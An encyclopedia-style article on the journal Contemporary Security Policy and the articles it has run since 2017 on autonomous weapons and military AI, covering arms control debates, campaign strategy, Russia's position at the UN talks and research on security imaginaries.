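# Contemporary Security Policy: the journal's work on autonomous weapons and military AI

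## What is Contemporary Security Policy, and how did it come to autonomous weapons?

Contemporary Security Policy is a peer-reviewed journal on international security, which Taylor and Francis publishes under its Routledge imprint. It began in 1980 as a journal of arms control. Since 2017 it has run a small series of articles on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Some of the articles deal more broadly with military AI, meaning any military use of artificial intelligence. The articles discuss how autonomous weapons would affect the rules on killing in war, whether a treaty could restrain them, and why governments see them so differently.

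### From Arms Control to Contemporary Security Policy

The journal first appeared in May 1980 as *Arms Control*, with an editorial statement by Ian Bellany, a British political scientist. Its early issues covered Cold War subjects, including the strategic arms talks between Washington and Moscow, verification methods, missile defence and the negotiations on chemical weapons. In 1993 it published an article titled "The 'End' of Nuclear Arms Control".

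Terry Terriff and Stuart Croft became co-editors in 1991, and a later editorial in *Contemporary Security Policy* credits them with turning the old journal into the present one. Issues from 1991 carried the double title *Arms Control: Contemporary Security Policy*, and the journal dropped "Arms Control" from its title in 1994, according to its publication history. The London firm Frank Cass published the journal before Routledge did, and the College of Europe's catalogue entry lists both. The new journal still covered arms control and disarmament, along with peacekeeping, conflict resolution, defence policy and strategic culture.

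In 2016, Aaron and Regina Karp of Old Dominion University in Virginia handed the journal over to Hylke Dijkstra of Maastricht University. In his opening editorial, Dijkstra complained that academic journals neglected their readers and warned against becoming a "graveyard where research finds its final resting place" (quoted in Maastricht University, *First issue of Contemporary Security Policy by Hylke Dijkstra*, 2016). The journal now has three editors, Jenne, Dunn Cavelty and Reykers, who introduced themselves at the start of volume 45 in *Message from the incoming editors* (2024). One of them, Myriam Dunn Cavelty, had already co-written a handbook chapter on "killer robots" and preventive arms control in 2016.

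The stated aim of Contemporary Security Policy is to publish theoretical research on practical problems of conflict, for policy analysts as well as academics. The editor-in-chief reads each manuscript first and sends the suitable ones to at least two referees. Authors and referees do not learn each other's names, and research articles in special issues go through the same procedure. In June 2025, Contemporary Security Policy (2025) reported that it ranked 17th among 738 politics and international relations journals in Scopus, a citation database. Journal Metrics' *Contemporary Security Policy* gives an impact factor of 5.0 for 2025, roughly the number of citations a recent article receives in a year. Both figures are high for the field, but they measure attention from other scholars, not from diplomats.

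### The terms and the UN talks

Most definitions of an autonomous weapon describe what the machine does, whatever technology it runs on. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* adopts a typical definition, under which autonomous weapons are robot weapons that, once launched, "select and engage targets without further human intervention". Governments define them differently, as shown by the statements collected in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In 2017, Norway excluded highly automatic weapons that already operate within tight limits of space and time, while the Netherlands counted a weapon as autonomous even if a human had decided to deploy it, provided that nobody could stop the attack after launch. A defensive gun that shoots down incoming missiles may count as autonomous under one definition but not another.

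UN papers use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. Nonproliferation eLearning's *Autonomy in weapons systems*, a teaching text on arms control, argues against both adjectives because non-lethal force also raises concerns and "autonomy" suggests a machine that can reason and bear responsibility. The text focuses instead on which functions people have handed over to machines.

Much of the legal argument concerns international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid unnecessary suffering. Many who want new rules call for "meaningful human control", which would require people to keep real control over selecting and engaging targets. This would be a positive obligation, something states must do, and it can be combined with a ban on certain weapons. One widely discussed scheme, as Nonproliferation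 eLearning describes it, would prohibit weapons that target people or that nobody can control, and would set limits of time and place on the rest.

The diplomacy started outside government, when a group of scholars founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009. In 2012 the US Department of Defense issued the first military doctrine on autonomy in weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty, began work in 2013. O'Connell recounts in *Banning Autonomous Killing* that in April of that year the UN special rapporteur Christof Heyns called for a moratorium on taking fully autonomous weapons beyond the design stage.

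States began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. They met informally for three years. In 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts, open to the treaty's member states, took over the work, and in 2019 the members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles. By the end of 2020 they still had not agreed to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons.

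One reason is that the CCW by custom decides by consensus, so a single determined state can hold up the rest. The other is that armed forces value the weapons. The same forum banned blinding lasers in 1995, but, as Nonproliferation eLearning points out, those lasers were a niche capability that armies could give up without losing much. Many governments expect autonomy, by contrast, to change warfare as a whole.

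### The journal's work on humanitarian arms control

The journal had published work on humanitarian arms control long before it turned to autonomous weapons. This kind of diplomacy tries to outlaw weapons because of what they do to people, often through alliances of campaigners and smaller states. Neil Cooper examined it in the journal in 2011 using securitization theory, which studies how speakers turn an issue into a matter of security that justifies exceptional measures. Cooper's subtitle describes weapons moving along a "security continuum", a useful image for autonomous weapons, whose place on any such scale is still open.

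In 2012, Ritu Mathur studied the International Committee of the Red Cross's work in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) and the campaign on landmines, focusing on the practices that turn humanitarian concern into law. Marianne Hanson's 2018 article traced the humanitarian efforts that led to the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which the nuclear powers refused to join. Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer later cited both works when they asked whether the same methods suit autonomous weapons.

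### Haas and Fischer on targeted killing

Autonomous weapons came into the journal through a special issue on targeted killing, published in August 2017. Its introduction, *The transformation of targeted killing and international order* (Senn and Troy, 2017), describes how the practice had changed since about 2000. More states were killing chosen individuals, and the number of missions had risen sharply. Drones let states watch a person for long periods and strike at little risk to themselves, and nearly 30 countries already had armed drone programmes. Governments that used to deny targeted killings had also begun to defend them publicly. The special issue examines how these changes would affect international order, by which Senn and Troy mean both the regular behaviour of states and the norms and rules behind it.

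In *The evolution of targeted killing practices* (2017), Haas and Fischer, two researchers at the Center for Security Studies of ETH Zurich, look beyond the war on terror to a future in which states can use autonomous aircraft to kill particular people. They conclude that the practice may spread from counter-terrorism to other conflicts, including wars between states.

The argument joins a new capability to an old doctrine from Western air-power theory. In effects-based operations, a version of the doctrine that Senn and Troy summarise, planners picture the enemy as a network and assume that it will weaken or collapse once they remove its central nodes. Leaders are the obvious nodes, and Haas and Fischer think that US targeted killing under President Obama fitted this thinking very well, even though White House staff and the CIA had unusual influence over who was killed. They argue that a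 military that already thinks this way will fit autonomous weapons into its existing plans.

Older drones were slow, depended on a radio link to a distant pilot, and flew over countries that could not or did not shoot them down. Using them to hunt someone in a state with good air defences and jamming equipment would be much harder. An aircraft that can find and attack its target alone does not need the link, so in principle it could reach the leaders of a well-armed state. Haas and Fischer cite press reports from 2013 and 2016 on South Korean plans to strike North Korea's leadership, so "decapitation" between states was not a new idea when they wrote.

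Senn and Troy draw two consequences for international order from the article. Crises could escalate more easily, because a government that expects to lose its leaders in the first hours of a war has a reason to shoot first. The norms on the use of force could also erode further. In 15th- and 16th-century Europe, rulers killed foreign leaders often and without much moral scandal, whereas most states today regard such a killing as both illegal and wrong. Haas and Fischer fear that a cheap and reliable means of killing leaders would weaken that judgement.

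Haas and Fischer think international regulation is unlikely to forestall this process. Political and military leaders may insist on keeping central control of such operations, which could reduce the disruption but not remove it. Haas and Fischer also note early signs in 2017 that the Trump administration was loosening central control over strikes, which made even this restraint look unreliable.

Haas and Fischer narrow the problem of definition by considering only aerial weapons used for targeted killing. They also draw on the 2012 US directive, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention after activation. This definition is somewhat hard to apply to targeted killing, because someone has already put a name on a list before the aircraft takes off. If the machine then searches for the named person and fires, it is unclear whether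 it has "selected" a target or only recognised one. A reader who thinks it only recognised one could deny that the weapon is autonomous at all, and could add that humans kept control of the decision that counts. The dangers Haas and Fischer describe would be much the same under either reading, which suggests that their case depends less on the definition than the Geneva talks do.

Haas and Fischer's concern is also separate from the main legal dispute. Opponents of autonomous weapons often say that the machines are too unpredictable to tell civilians from combatants and are therefore unlawful in themselves. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) rejects this, arguing that the principle of distinction chiefly regulates how people use weapons, and only secondarily the weapons themselves. Even if that is right, Haas and Fischer's concern remains, because it is about use. An aircraft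 that could discriminate perfectly would make the problem worse, since a weapon that kills one minister and nobody else is more tempting to use than one that flattens the street.

The weaker part of the argument is the large role it gives autonomy. States tried to kill enemy leaders with piloted aircraft and missiles long before; the United States opened the 2003 Iraq war with a strike meant for Saddam Hussein. Autonomy may lower the cost and risk of such attempts, but states already wanted to make them. Another contributor to the special issue, Großklaus, explains the decline of the norm against assassination as a long process rooted in changing ideas about sovereignty and liberal values, and gives the technology a smaller part. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* also plays down the novelty of autonomy, arguing that remote warfare had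 already set precedents for gradually giving up human control.

The doctrine is also in doubt. Senn and Troy list some studies that find killing leaders weakens an enemy, and others that find no effect or a worse conflict afterwards. In a 2008 memorandum that Haas and Fischer themselves cite, General James Mattis told US Joint Forces Command to stop using the language of effects-based operations. The drone campaigns grew despite the dispute among scholars. The prediction holds if governments believe decapitation works, or find it easier than the alternatives.

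### The articles since 2017

Later contributors turned from the battlefield to the negotiations. Matthijs Maas wrote about arms control for military AI in 2019, and Rosert and Sauer wrote in 2020 about campaign strategy and framing, which is how advocates describe an issue to make an audience understand and care about it. Anna Nadibaidze examined Russia's position in 2022. Dominika Kunertova's 2023 article is only loosely related to autonomous weapons, because it covers drones in Ukraine, most of which people still steered. In April 2025 the journal announced an article by Windfeld on how legal, technical and military experts compete to define LAWS.

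The special issue of 2026 has the title "Imaginaries of Technology, War, and International Security". An imaginary is a collectively held picture of how the world is and should be, which shapes what people think possible and legitimate. Biegon, Ølgaard and Watts (2026), in *Interrogating the imaginary turn*, introduce the issue, and Mawdsley and Martins (2025), in *War economy vs European Silicon Valley*, apply the idea to the EU's defence industry. The journal does not appear to have given a whole issue to autonomous weapons alone. The main articles, by date of first publication, are these:

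| Year | Article | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Haas and Fischer, *The evolution of targeted killing practices* | Autonomous aircraft and the spread of targeted killing |
| 2019 | Maas, *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* | Lessons from nuclear weapons |
| 2020 | Rosert and Sauer, *How (not) to stop the killer robots* | Strategies of disarmament campaigns |
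| 2022 | Nadibaidze, *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* | Russia at the UN talks |
| 2023 | Kunertova, *Drones have boots* | Drones in Russia's war in Ukraine |
| 2025 | Windfeld, *Struggles over epistemic capital* | Expert disputes over defining LAWS |
| 2025 | Mawdsley and Martins, *War economy vs European Silicon Valley* | Rival visions of EU defence innovation |
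| 2026 | Biegon and colleagues, *Interrogating the imaginary turn* | Introduction to the special issue on imaginaries |

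## Can arms control work for military AI, and how should campaigners pursue it?

Haas and Fischer expected little from international regulation. Two years later Maas, then a doctoral fellow in law at the University of Copenhagen, was more hopeful. In *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), he asks what governments that want to prevent, channel or contain the military use of AI can learn from the history of nuclear arms control. He concludes that norms built into institutions can slow the spread of a weapon, and that organised groups of experts can get arms control started. He also warns that many military AI systems will stay prone to accidents, so assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

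### The nuclear record

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Only nine have them today, partly because of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Under the treaty, the recognised nuclear powers promised to disarm eventually, and the other members promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, writes that governments face a deep stigma if they consider operating outside the treaty. The case fits Maas's lesson about norms, since several states that could have built a bomb did not.

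Political scientists call a network of specialists with common knowledge, methods and aims an "epistemic community". The best-known nuclear example concerns missile defence. Around 1960, American strategists and scientists worked out that defending cities against missiles could be dangerous, because a government that felt protected might be more willing to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to overcome the defences. Soviet leaders did not accept this at first, and Premier Alexei Kosygin argued in favour of missile defences to President Johnson in 1967. Scientists from both countries kept discussing the matter, partly at the Pugwash Conferences on science and world affairs, and in 1972 the two governments signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. In a 1992 article, the political scientist Emanuel Adler gave the American experts much of the credit. The defences were also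 expensive and did not work very well, which must have made the experts' argument easier to accept.

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the idea of a "normal accident" in his 1984 work on nuclear power stations and other hazardous systems. He thought serious accidents would happen occasionally, however careful the staff were, in systems where parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee and one failure quickly leads to the next. Nuclear forces have the same features. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, recall that in September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles because its satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, distrusted the system and declared a false alarm instead of following procedure.

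Petrov's decision can support either side of the argument about human control. A person stopped the error, but he had a few minutes to think, and another officer might well have passed the warning on. Weapons that fight at machine speed would leave an operator less time.

### How far the comparison holds

Maas accepts that AI differs from nuclear weapons in important ways, two of which Hatz (2025) cites in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works. AI is a general-purpose technology, so Maas does not regard competition in AI as a whole as an arms race, although its military uses could produce one. Checking whether states comply would also be much harder than with nuclear weapons.

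McNamara, a researcher at the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, finds that the lessons on norms and experts apply less well outside the nuclear field. Stigma was not the only barrier to nuclear weapons, which are also very hard to make. Many AI techniques are easy to copy once someone has paid for the first version, so arms control would depend more on stigma. Nuclear scientists also worked on government programmes, whereas much of today's AI expertise is in companies with money at stake. McNamara suggests starting with narrow military subjects such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing, but in January 2024 he thought even that unlikely.

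A weapon's military usefulness may affect whether arms control succeeds more than any norm does. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet governments have widely rejected chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. They argue that this is because nuclear weapons are uniquely valuable to the states that have them. Many armed forces expect AI to be very valuable as well. AI arms control also lacks an advantage of the Cold War treaties, which often needed only two governments to agree.

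Lamberth and Scharre see a closer parallel in the weapons of the industrial age. Leading powers met more than 15 times between 1868 and 1938 to discuss limits on submarines, aircraft, poison gas and other weapons, with modest results. Some rules failed because their drafters wrongly predicted how armies would use the technology. For example, the ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas released from projectiles, and Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres.

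One of their cases also links Maas's lessons on accidents and norms. Early in the Second World War, Britain and Germany held back from bombing each other's cities. In August 1940 German bombers strayed off target and hit central London. Britain retaliated against Berlin, and the restraint collapsed. If autonomous weapons are as accident-prone as Maas believes, they would put a similar strain on any norm meant to restrain them.

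Limits on military AI would also be hard to verify. Inspectors under a 1987 US-Soviet treaty measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from the outside. No comparable test exists for software. Lamberth and Scharre note that a state could install new code as soon as the inspectors left. They suggest regulating what other states can see, for instance by prohibiting all armed small drones, autonomous or not. That would be easier to check, but after the war in Ukraine few armies would accept it.

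Fujimoto and Benz, who work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, still take nuclear arms control as their main model because it is the fullest record of hostile superpowers building agreements that each could verify. Their own evidence is discouraging. No current method can verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had a formal verification system, partly because so much biological research is private and has civilian uses, and military AI looks even harder to verify. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to lead the development of verification tools and to talk to arms control specialists, as the Pugwash scientists did. Maas draws a similar lesson about experts, though the technical problem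 here is harder.

Hatz defends the nuclear comparison on different grounds. Even where AI and nuclear weapons differ, the comparison can supply concepts such as deterrence and warnings about policies that failed, and it can make bold proposals thinkable. That seems right, but Maas needs a stronger claim. If differences are as instructive as similarities, the comparison cannot establish that arms control for military AI is viable. The nuclear record does establish that states sometimes restrain themselves over weapons they value. Maas may have become more cautious. In his 2025 book, which Chesterman (2026) reviews in *Architecture Without an Architect*, past arms control gives reasons for both optimism and pessimism, and small, informal groups of like-minded participants may have to settle the norms first.

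### Lasers, landmines and killer robots

Rosert and Sauer (2020), in *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, quote Maas's view that states can slow, channel or stop arms races, and ask how campaigners could bring about a treaty. They think the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots has copied earlier successful campaigns too closely. To test this, they compare it with the campaigns that led to the bans on blinding lasers in 1995 and anti-personnel landmines in 1997. They divide each strategy into how campaigners described the issue, whom they won over and which institution they worked through.

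| Component | Blinding lasers | Landmines | Autonomous weapons, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue | Permanent blinding as needless cruelty to soldiers | Maimed civilians, lost farmland, cost of clearance | "Killer robots" that cannot tell civilians from combatants |
| Actors | Sweden, Switzerland, the Red Cross and later Human Rights Watch | Over 1,000 organisations, with Canada in the lead | 160 organisations and 30 states, with no leading state |
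| Institution | Inside the CCW | Outside the UN, with majority voting possible | Inside the CCW, under consensus |

In the campaign against blinding lasers, the International Committee of the Red Cross held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 and tried to persuade governments without shaming them in public. The United States first opposed a ban and later led support for it, though it insisted on narrow wording. The ban covers lasers designed to cause permanent blindness but not those that blind by accident. Lamberth and Scharre see an advantage in banning an intended use, because such a ban does not depend on predicting how lasers will develop.

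Banning landmines required a public campaign because armies had used them for decades and regarded them as legitimate defences. Campaigners collected figures from field hospitals, showed photographs of people who had lost limbs and cited studies that cast doubt on the mines' military value. When the CCW agreed only on weak restrictions, Canada moved the negotiations outside it. Governments finished the treaty in 14 months under rules that gave full voting rights only to states that supported a ban. China, India and Russia did not take part.

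By 2020 the campaign against autonomous weapons had organisations in 66 countries, and the UN Secretary-General had put the subject on his disarmament agenda. Rosert and Sauer find little wrong with the campaign's persuasion and coalition-building, but they object to how it described the weapons and to its growing interest in leaving the CCW.

Both earlier campaigns succeeded, and without a failed one for comparison, it is hard to tell whether good strategy won the bans or armies could simply do without the weapons. Rosert and Sauer acknowledge that their method cannot rank the components by importance or identify which combination is enough.

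### A function, not a kind of weapon

Rosert and Sauer doubt that autonomous weapons form a category, or at least one that includes everything it should and nothing else. An inspector can recognise a landmine, but autonomy is a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, in different degrees and for different tasks. A pilot might choose a drone's target on one mission and its software might choose on the next, with no visible change to the drone.

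This complicates a campaign that relies on stigma, because stigma needs a clear line between forbidden and acceptable weapons, and harm that people can picture. Lasers blind and mines tear off limbs, but autonomous weapons would leave no characteristic injury, and in 2020 there were no photographs of victims. The phrase "killer robots" supplied an image from science fiction instead, which drew attention but also let opponents dismiss the subject as speculation about the distant future. Yet some existing weapons, such as the Israeli Harpy, already pick and attack targets without human intervention.

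Rosert and Sauer think the campaign's argument that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate will weaken as the technology improves, because these weapons might eventually comply with international humanitarian law as well as remotely operated ones, or better. The campaign against blinding lasers never faced this problem, since a better blinding laser blinds people more reliably. Criticizing autonomous weapons for their errors also encourages engineers to fix those errors, and some will probably succeed.

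### What Rosert and Sauer propose

Rosert and Sauer recommend that campaigners argue mainly from human dignity. On this view, letting a machine decide whether someone lives or dies treats that person as an object, even if the machine hits the right target. This argument would apply to the perfectly discriminating aircraft that made Haas and Fischer's scenario so troubling, whereas the objection that autonomous weapons are indiscriminate would not.

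The dignity argument also has difficulties. A shell, too, kills people whom nobody has considered individually, and it is not obvious why a machine's choice offends their dignity more. A defender could reply that the gunner at least decided to fire at that place and time, whereas a machine that sorts people into targets leaves no such decision to anyone. This reply works for weapons that target people, but it is much weaker for a weapon like the Harpy, which attacks radars. Dignity is also abstract, while the campaign research that Rosert and Sauer use recommends simple, concrete and emotional messages. However, they point to polls in which majorities in many countries opposed autonomous weapons mainly because the weapons would cross a moral line, so the public may find the idea less abstract than it sounds.

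They next propose replacing the call for a ban with a positive obligation to maintain human control, written into international humanitarian law. Lawyers would no longer have to define an autonomous weapon, because the rule would apply to every weapon. The campaign had already begun to move toward this approach in 2019.

A positive obligation is less simple than a ban, however. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. The old law on submarines, for example, required them to surface, give warning and take the crew aboard before sinking a merchant ship. Germany at first tried to comply in the First World War, but surfacing exposed its submarines to fire from merchant ships with even light guns. A duty of human control could be similarly hard to follow if it kept a drone dependent on a radio link that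 the enemy was jamming.

Finally, Rosert and Sauer want supporters to stay in the CCW and challenge its use of consensus voting. The convention does not necessarily require consensus, so in theory its members could decide by majority.

They thought it too early to leave because the campaign lacked a critical mass. The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink had estimated that a norm begins to spread rapidly once about a third of all states support it, including influential ones. That is about 64 of the UN's 193 members. In 2020 the campaign had 30 states, or 16 per cent, behind a ban. Most of them were in the Global South, and Austria was the only EU member.

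Finnemore and Sikkink illustrated their one-third estimate with landmines, where about 60 states backed a ban by May 1997, but one success does not show how many supporters another campaign needs at the start. Only 25 states supported Sweden's declaration on cluster munitions at the CCW in 2006, fewer than later backed a ban on autonomous weapons. Norway still took the issue outside the CCW and had a treaty two years later. The count also depends on what qualifies as support. The Non-Aligned Movement, with about 120 members, had already called for new law on autonomous weapons, and if such calls are included, the campaign was well past a third. Rosert and Sauer also recognize that the campaign mainly lacked influence, noting that no state had taken the lead as Canada did on landmines and that Norway and Canada had stayed relatively quiet.

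AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, argues for the opposite course, proposing that willing states copy the Norwegian process, with a deadline, voting and a place for civil society. The cluster munitions treaty has 111 members, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. It has made using the weapons more damaging to a government's reputation, but both Russia and Ukraine have still used them.

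Voting inside the CCW would keep the major military powers in the negotiations, which is an advantage over a separate treaty. But it would not bind them, because a CCW protocol applies only to states that accept it. A government such as Russia's, which doubted that the subject was even ripe for discussion, would probably also defend the consensus rule as stubbornly as it opposed a treaty. The proposal therefore looks like the least practical of the three.

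### Disputes over stigma and human control

In *When stigmatization does not work* (2023), Anzhelika Solovyeva and Nik Hynek offer a different explanation for the campaign's lack of success. They challenge the assumption that strong stigma is always the best route to disarmament. They argue that the campaign has "over-securitized" autonomous weapons, presenting them as such an extreme threat that the effort has become counterproductive.

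Both pairs of scholars dislike the science-fiction image, but they would draw different lessons. Rosert and Sauer still want the public to reject autonomous weapons more sharply, and expect the dignity argument to achieve this. If Solovyeva and Hynek are right, an absolute moral claim could make the problem worse, and campaigners would do better with a more modest, technical case. The laser ban gives their view some support, since quiet expert persuasion achieved it, but it supports the military explanation just as well, because armies did not badly need blinding lasers. Campaign strategy probably matters most for weapons of middling military value, where governments can still change their minds, and it is doubtful that autonomous weapons are among them.

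The journal's two articles also disagree about human control. Rosert and Sauer would make it the centre of a treaty, while Maas considers assurances of it largely inadequate. Part of this disagreement disappears if the law requires more than an operator who can press a button. The law could limit how long a weapon searches, how large an area it covers and how quickly it acts, which would leave people time to notice a mistake. These limits would reduce the conditions that Perrow blamed for accidents, but they would also remove some of the speed that armies want from autonomy.

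The rest of the conflict comes from their different reasons for wanting control. For Rosert and Sauer, a human decision matters morally even if it makes the weapon no safer. Maas is concerned about accidents, which a sincere human decision does not prevent. An officer could weigh an attack carefully, approve it, and still set off a chain of events that nobody intended. A treaty based on dignity could permit the weapon used in that attack, so states worried about accidents would need separate rules on testing and on how their systems interact.

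## Why do states see autonomous weapons so differently?

Some governments may refuse a treaty however well campaigners argue for it, and Russia looks like one of them. Anna Nadibaidze, a researcher at the University of Southern Denmark, tried to explain its refusal in *Great power identity in Russia's position on autonomous weapons systems* (2022). She studied Russia's written papers and recordings of its statements at the CCW from 2014 to March 2022. She concludes that Russian leaders' view of their country as a great power guided its position, alongside their military interests.

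### A laggard that opposes limits

Most analysts explain Russia's position by its interests. The country has long borders, high personnel costs and an arms industry that lobbies for its products, and in 2017 President Putin said that whoever mastered AI would rule the world. On this account, Russia opposes new rules so that it can keep developing autonomous weapons.

Nadibaidze finds the explanation incomplete because Russia opposes a ban on autonomous weapons even though it is well behind the United States and China in AI. Russia spends less on research, has fewer specialists and imports much of its hardware, and the sanctions and emigration that followed its 2022 invasion of Ukraine made all this worse. A country that expects to lose a race should want to slow the leaders down, and governments have reasoned this way before. In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet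 Union proposed banning it. Pakistan, which is behind India in military technology, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons since 2013.

Russia's opposition to a treaty is puzzling, though perhaps less so than Nadibaidze suggests. Limits help a country that is behind only if the leading countries accept and obey them, and the United States also opposed a treaty. Russia was also further behind in AI research than in military robots, which it had already tested in Syria. Self-interest can therefore explain Russia's opposition, but it could have explained support for a ban just as well, so the explanation is incomplete.

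Nadibaidze bases her answer on constructivism, a school of international relations whose scholars study where states' interests come from instead of taking them as given. She identifies two lasting elements of Russia's great power identity. One is multipolarity, the belief that the world has several centres of power and that each should run its affairs without interference. The other is equal standing in world affairs. Russian officials often speak of equality among all states, but Nadibaidze thinks they mainly want equality with the other great powers.

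### What Russian diplomats said in Geneva

Russia has opposed a treaty on autonomous weapons, a political declaration and even a voluntary code of conduct. Its diplomats argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient and that new rules were premature because no fully autonomous weapon existed. They also suspected other governments' motives. In a 2018 paper, Russia warned against a definition that would sort weapons into "bad" and "good" according to the preferences of one group of states. It had made a similar complaint about the cluster munitions treaty, saying that certain governments had worded it to protect their own military advantages.

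Russia agreed with everyone else that people must keep control of weapons, but it wanted each state to decide how. In 2017 its delegation thought "meaningful human control" might be a useful concept. By 2019 it was calling such terms subjective and unrelated to law, and warning that governments could use them to pursue narrow national interests.

Russian statements about technology were more positive and not very consistent. Russian delegates wanted existing weapons left out of the talks, yet they cited the benefits of existing automated systems, such as fewer errors by tired or frightened operators. The United States, China and Israel also argued for the technology's value in similar terms, and even France and Germany worried that the debate might demonise it. Russia stood apart by rejecting even the modest results that many of these governments would accept.

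Some of Nadibaidze's most revealing evidence comes from the March 2022 meeting, held less than two weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Russian delegation complained that EU restrictions had put it in a "discriminatory position", a complaint that had little to do with weapons. It refused to discuss substance, which stalled the talks.

Russia's position has changed little since. The Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026) describes a Russian working paper from March 2024 and a statement to the UN General Assembly's First Committee in October 2025, in which Russia called moving the talks out of the CCW "counterproductive". Russia still opposes any binding instrument, but it now lists ways for a commander to keep control without watching each attack, including limits on targets, area and time, realistic testing, trained operators and a way to switch the weapon off.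 Many supporters of a treaty want much the same measures, but they disagree with Russia about who should set them and whether outsiders should be able to insist on them.

The war in Ukraine has damaged Russia's claim that good design and human oversight will protect civilians. Operators control some Russian drones through a fibre-optic cable that cannot be jammed, so they can see the target and call off the attack until the last moment. Russian forces have used such drones to hunt civilians, and human control did not protect civilians from operators who meant to hit them. According to the Lieber Institute, short-range drones killed 577 civilians and injured 3,288 in 2025, a 120 per cent increase in casualties from 2024.

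### Identity or interest?

Nadibaidze's evidence does not cleanly separate identity from interest. A government that cared only about keeping its weapons would also talk about sovereignty, because that is the most respectable reason for refusing outside rules. She does not claim that identity caused Russia's position in any simple sense, and says that her reading complements explanations based on interest. She interpreted the wider meaning of the texts rather than searching them for fixed terms such as "multipolarity". This lets her notice ideas that diplomats express indirectly, but also makes it easier to find great power identity in almost anything a Russian diplomat says.

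To tell whether identity or interest explains a state's position, it helps to look at cases where the two would lead to different behaviour. Russia's rejection of a voluntary code is one, because a code would have restricted its armed forces very little. Resentment over its status explains the refusal better than military need does, although legal caution could also have played a part, since voluntary rules might later become binding. China is harder to explain with Nadibaidze's argument. Its leaders also promote multipolarity and want equal treatment, but in 2018 China said it would support a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, a term it defined very narrowly. Belief in a multipolar world is therefore not enough to produce Russia's position. Something more particular to Russia must matter, possibly its feeling that the West denies it the status it deserves.

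Her advice to campaigners follows from the identity argument. Russian officials regard humanitarian arguments as a pretext, so she suggests putting more weight on accidental escalation, hacking, proliferation and effects on nuclear deterrence. Russia could then take part as a guarantor of global security. Rosert and Sauer recommend nearly the reverse, an appeal to human dignity, which is the kind of argument Moscow distrusts. She is probably right about which arguments suit Russia, but she expects it to remain very hard to persuade on any grounds, so campaigners might do better to choose arguments for governments that are still undecided. She also thinks a treaty without Russia could still set standards that make the weapons harder to justify.

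### What an imaginary is

Nadibaidze wants to show how identity made Russia's position "conceptually imaginable and politically possible", a phrase she takes from Stanislav Budnitsky's work on Russia's "great power imaginary". The 2026 special issue, edited by Tom Watts, Daniel Møller Ølgaard and Rubrick Biegon, is about this kind of explanation. In their introduction, Biegon and colleagues distinguish imagination, which is mainly an individual ability, from an imaginary, which a group shares. They sort the research into three overlapping traditions.

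The oldest is about social imaginaries. In *Modern Social Imaginaries* (2004), the philosopher Charles Taylor describes a social imaginary as the unspoken common understanding that lets people act together and regard their arrangements as legitimate. A familiar example is the nation as Benedict Anderson describes it, where most citizens will never meet but picture themselves as one community and may even die for it.

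Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries in 2009 by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Although the reactors were much alike, American officials mostly saw nuclear power as a dangerous force that the state had to contain, while South Korean officials saw it as a means of national development. Jasanoff later defined a sociotechnical imaginary as a vision of a desirable future, attainable through science and technology, that a group shares, builds into its institutions and acts out in public.

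Research on security imaginaries has a separate history and is not always about technology. In 1990, Mary Kaldor described the Cold War in Europe as an "imaginary war" kept going by exercises, war games and espionage. In 1999, Jutta Weldes defined a security imaginary as the stock of established meanings from which officials build their picture of the world, including who they are and who threatens them. She applied the idea to the Cuban missile crisis, in which Washington saw Soviet aggression while Moscow claimed to be defending an ally.

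Biegon and colleagues find that all three traditions give imaginaries the same six properties. An imaginary is shared, and it includes a view of how things ought to be. People use it to tell "us" from "them". It involves power, because some groups are better able than others to make their imaginary seem natural. It connects the future with a remembered past. It is also performative, meaning that people help make it true by acting on it. If officials call a weapon "disruptive", for example, armed forces may reorganise around it more than its technical abilities justify.

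An imaginary also differs from a narrative, which has a plot and characters. The imaginary is more like the background knowledge that makes the plot believable.

### The American offset

Watts's own article, *The offset imaginary* (2026), is about how American defence planners came to see AI as a central field of competition between great powers. He uses the security tradition and focuses on the Third Offset Strategy, which the Pentagon promoted in President Obama's last years in office.

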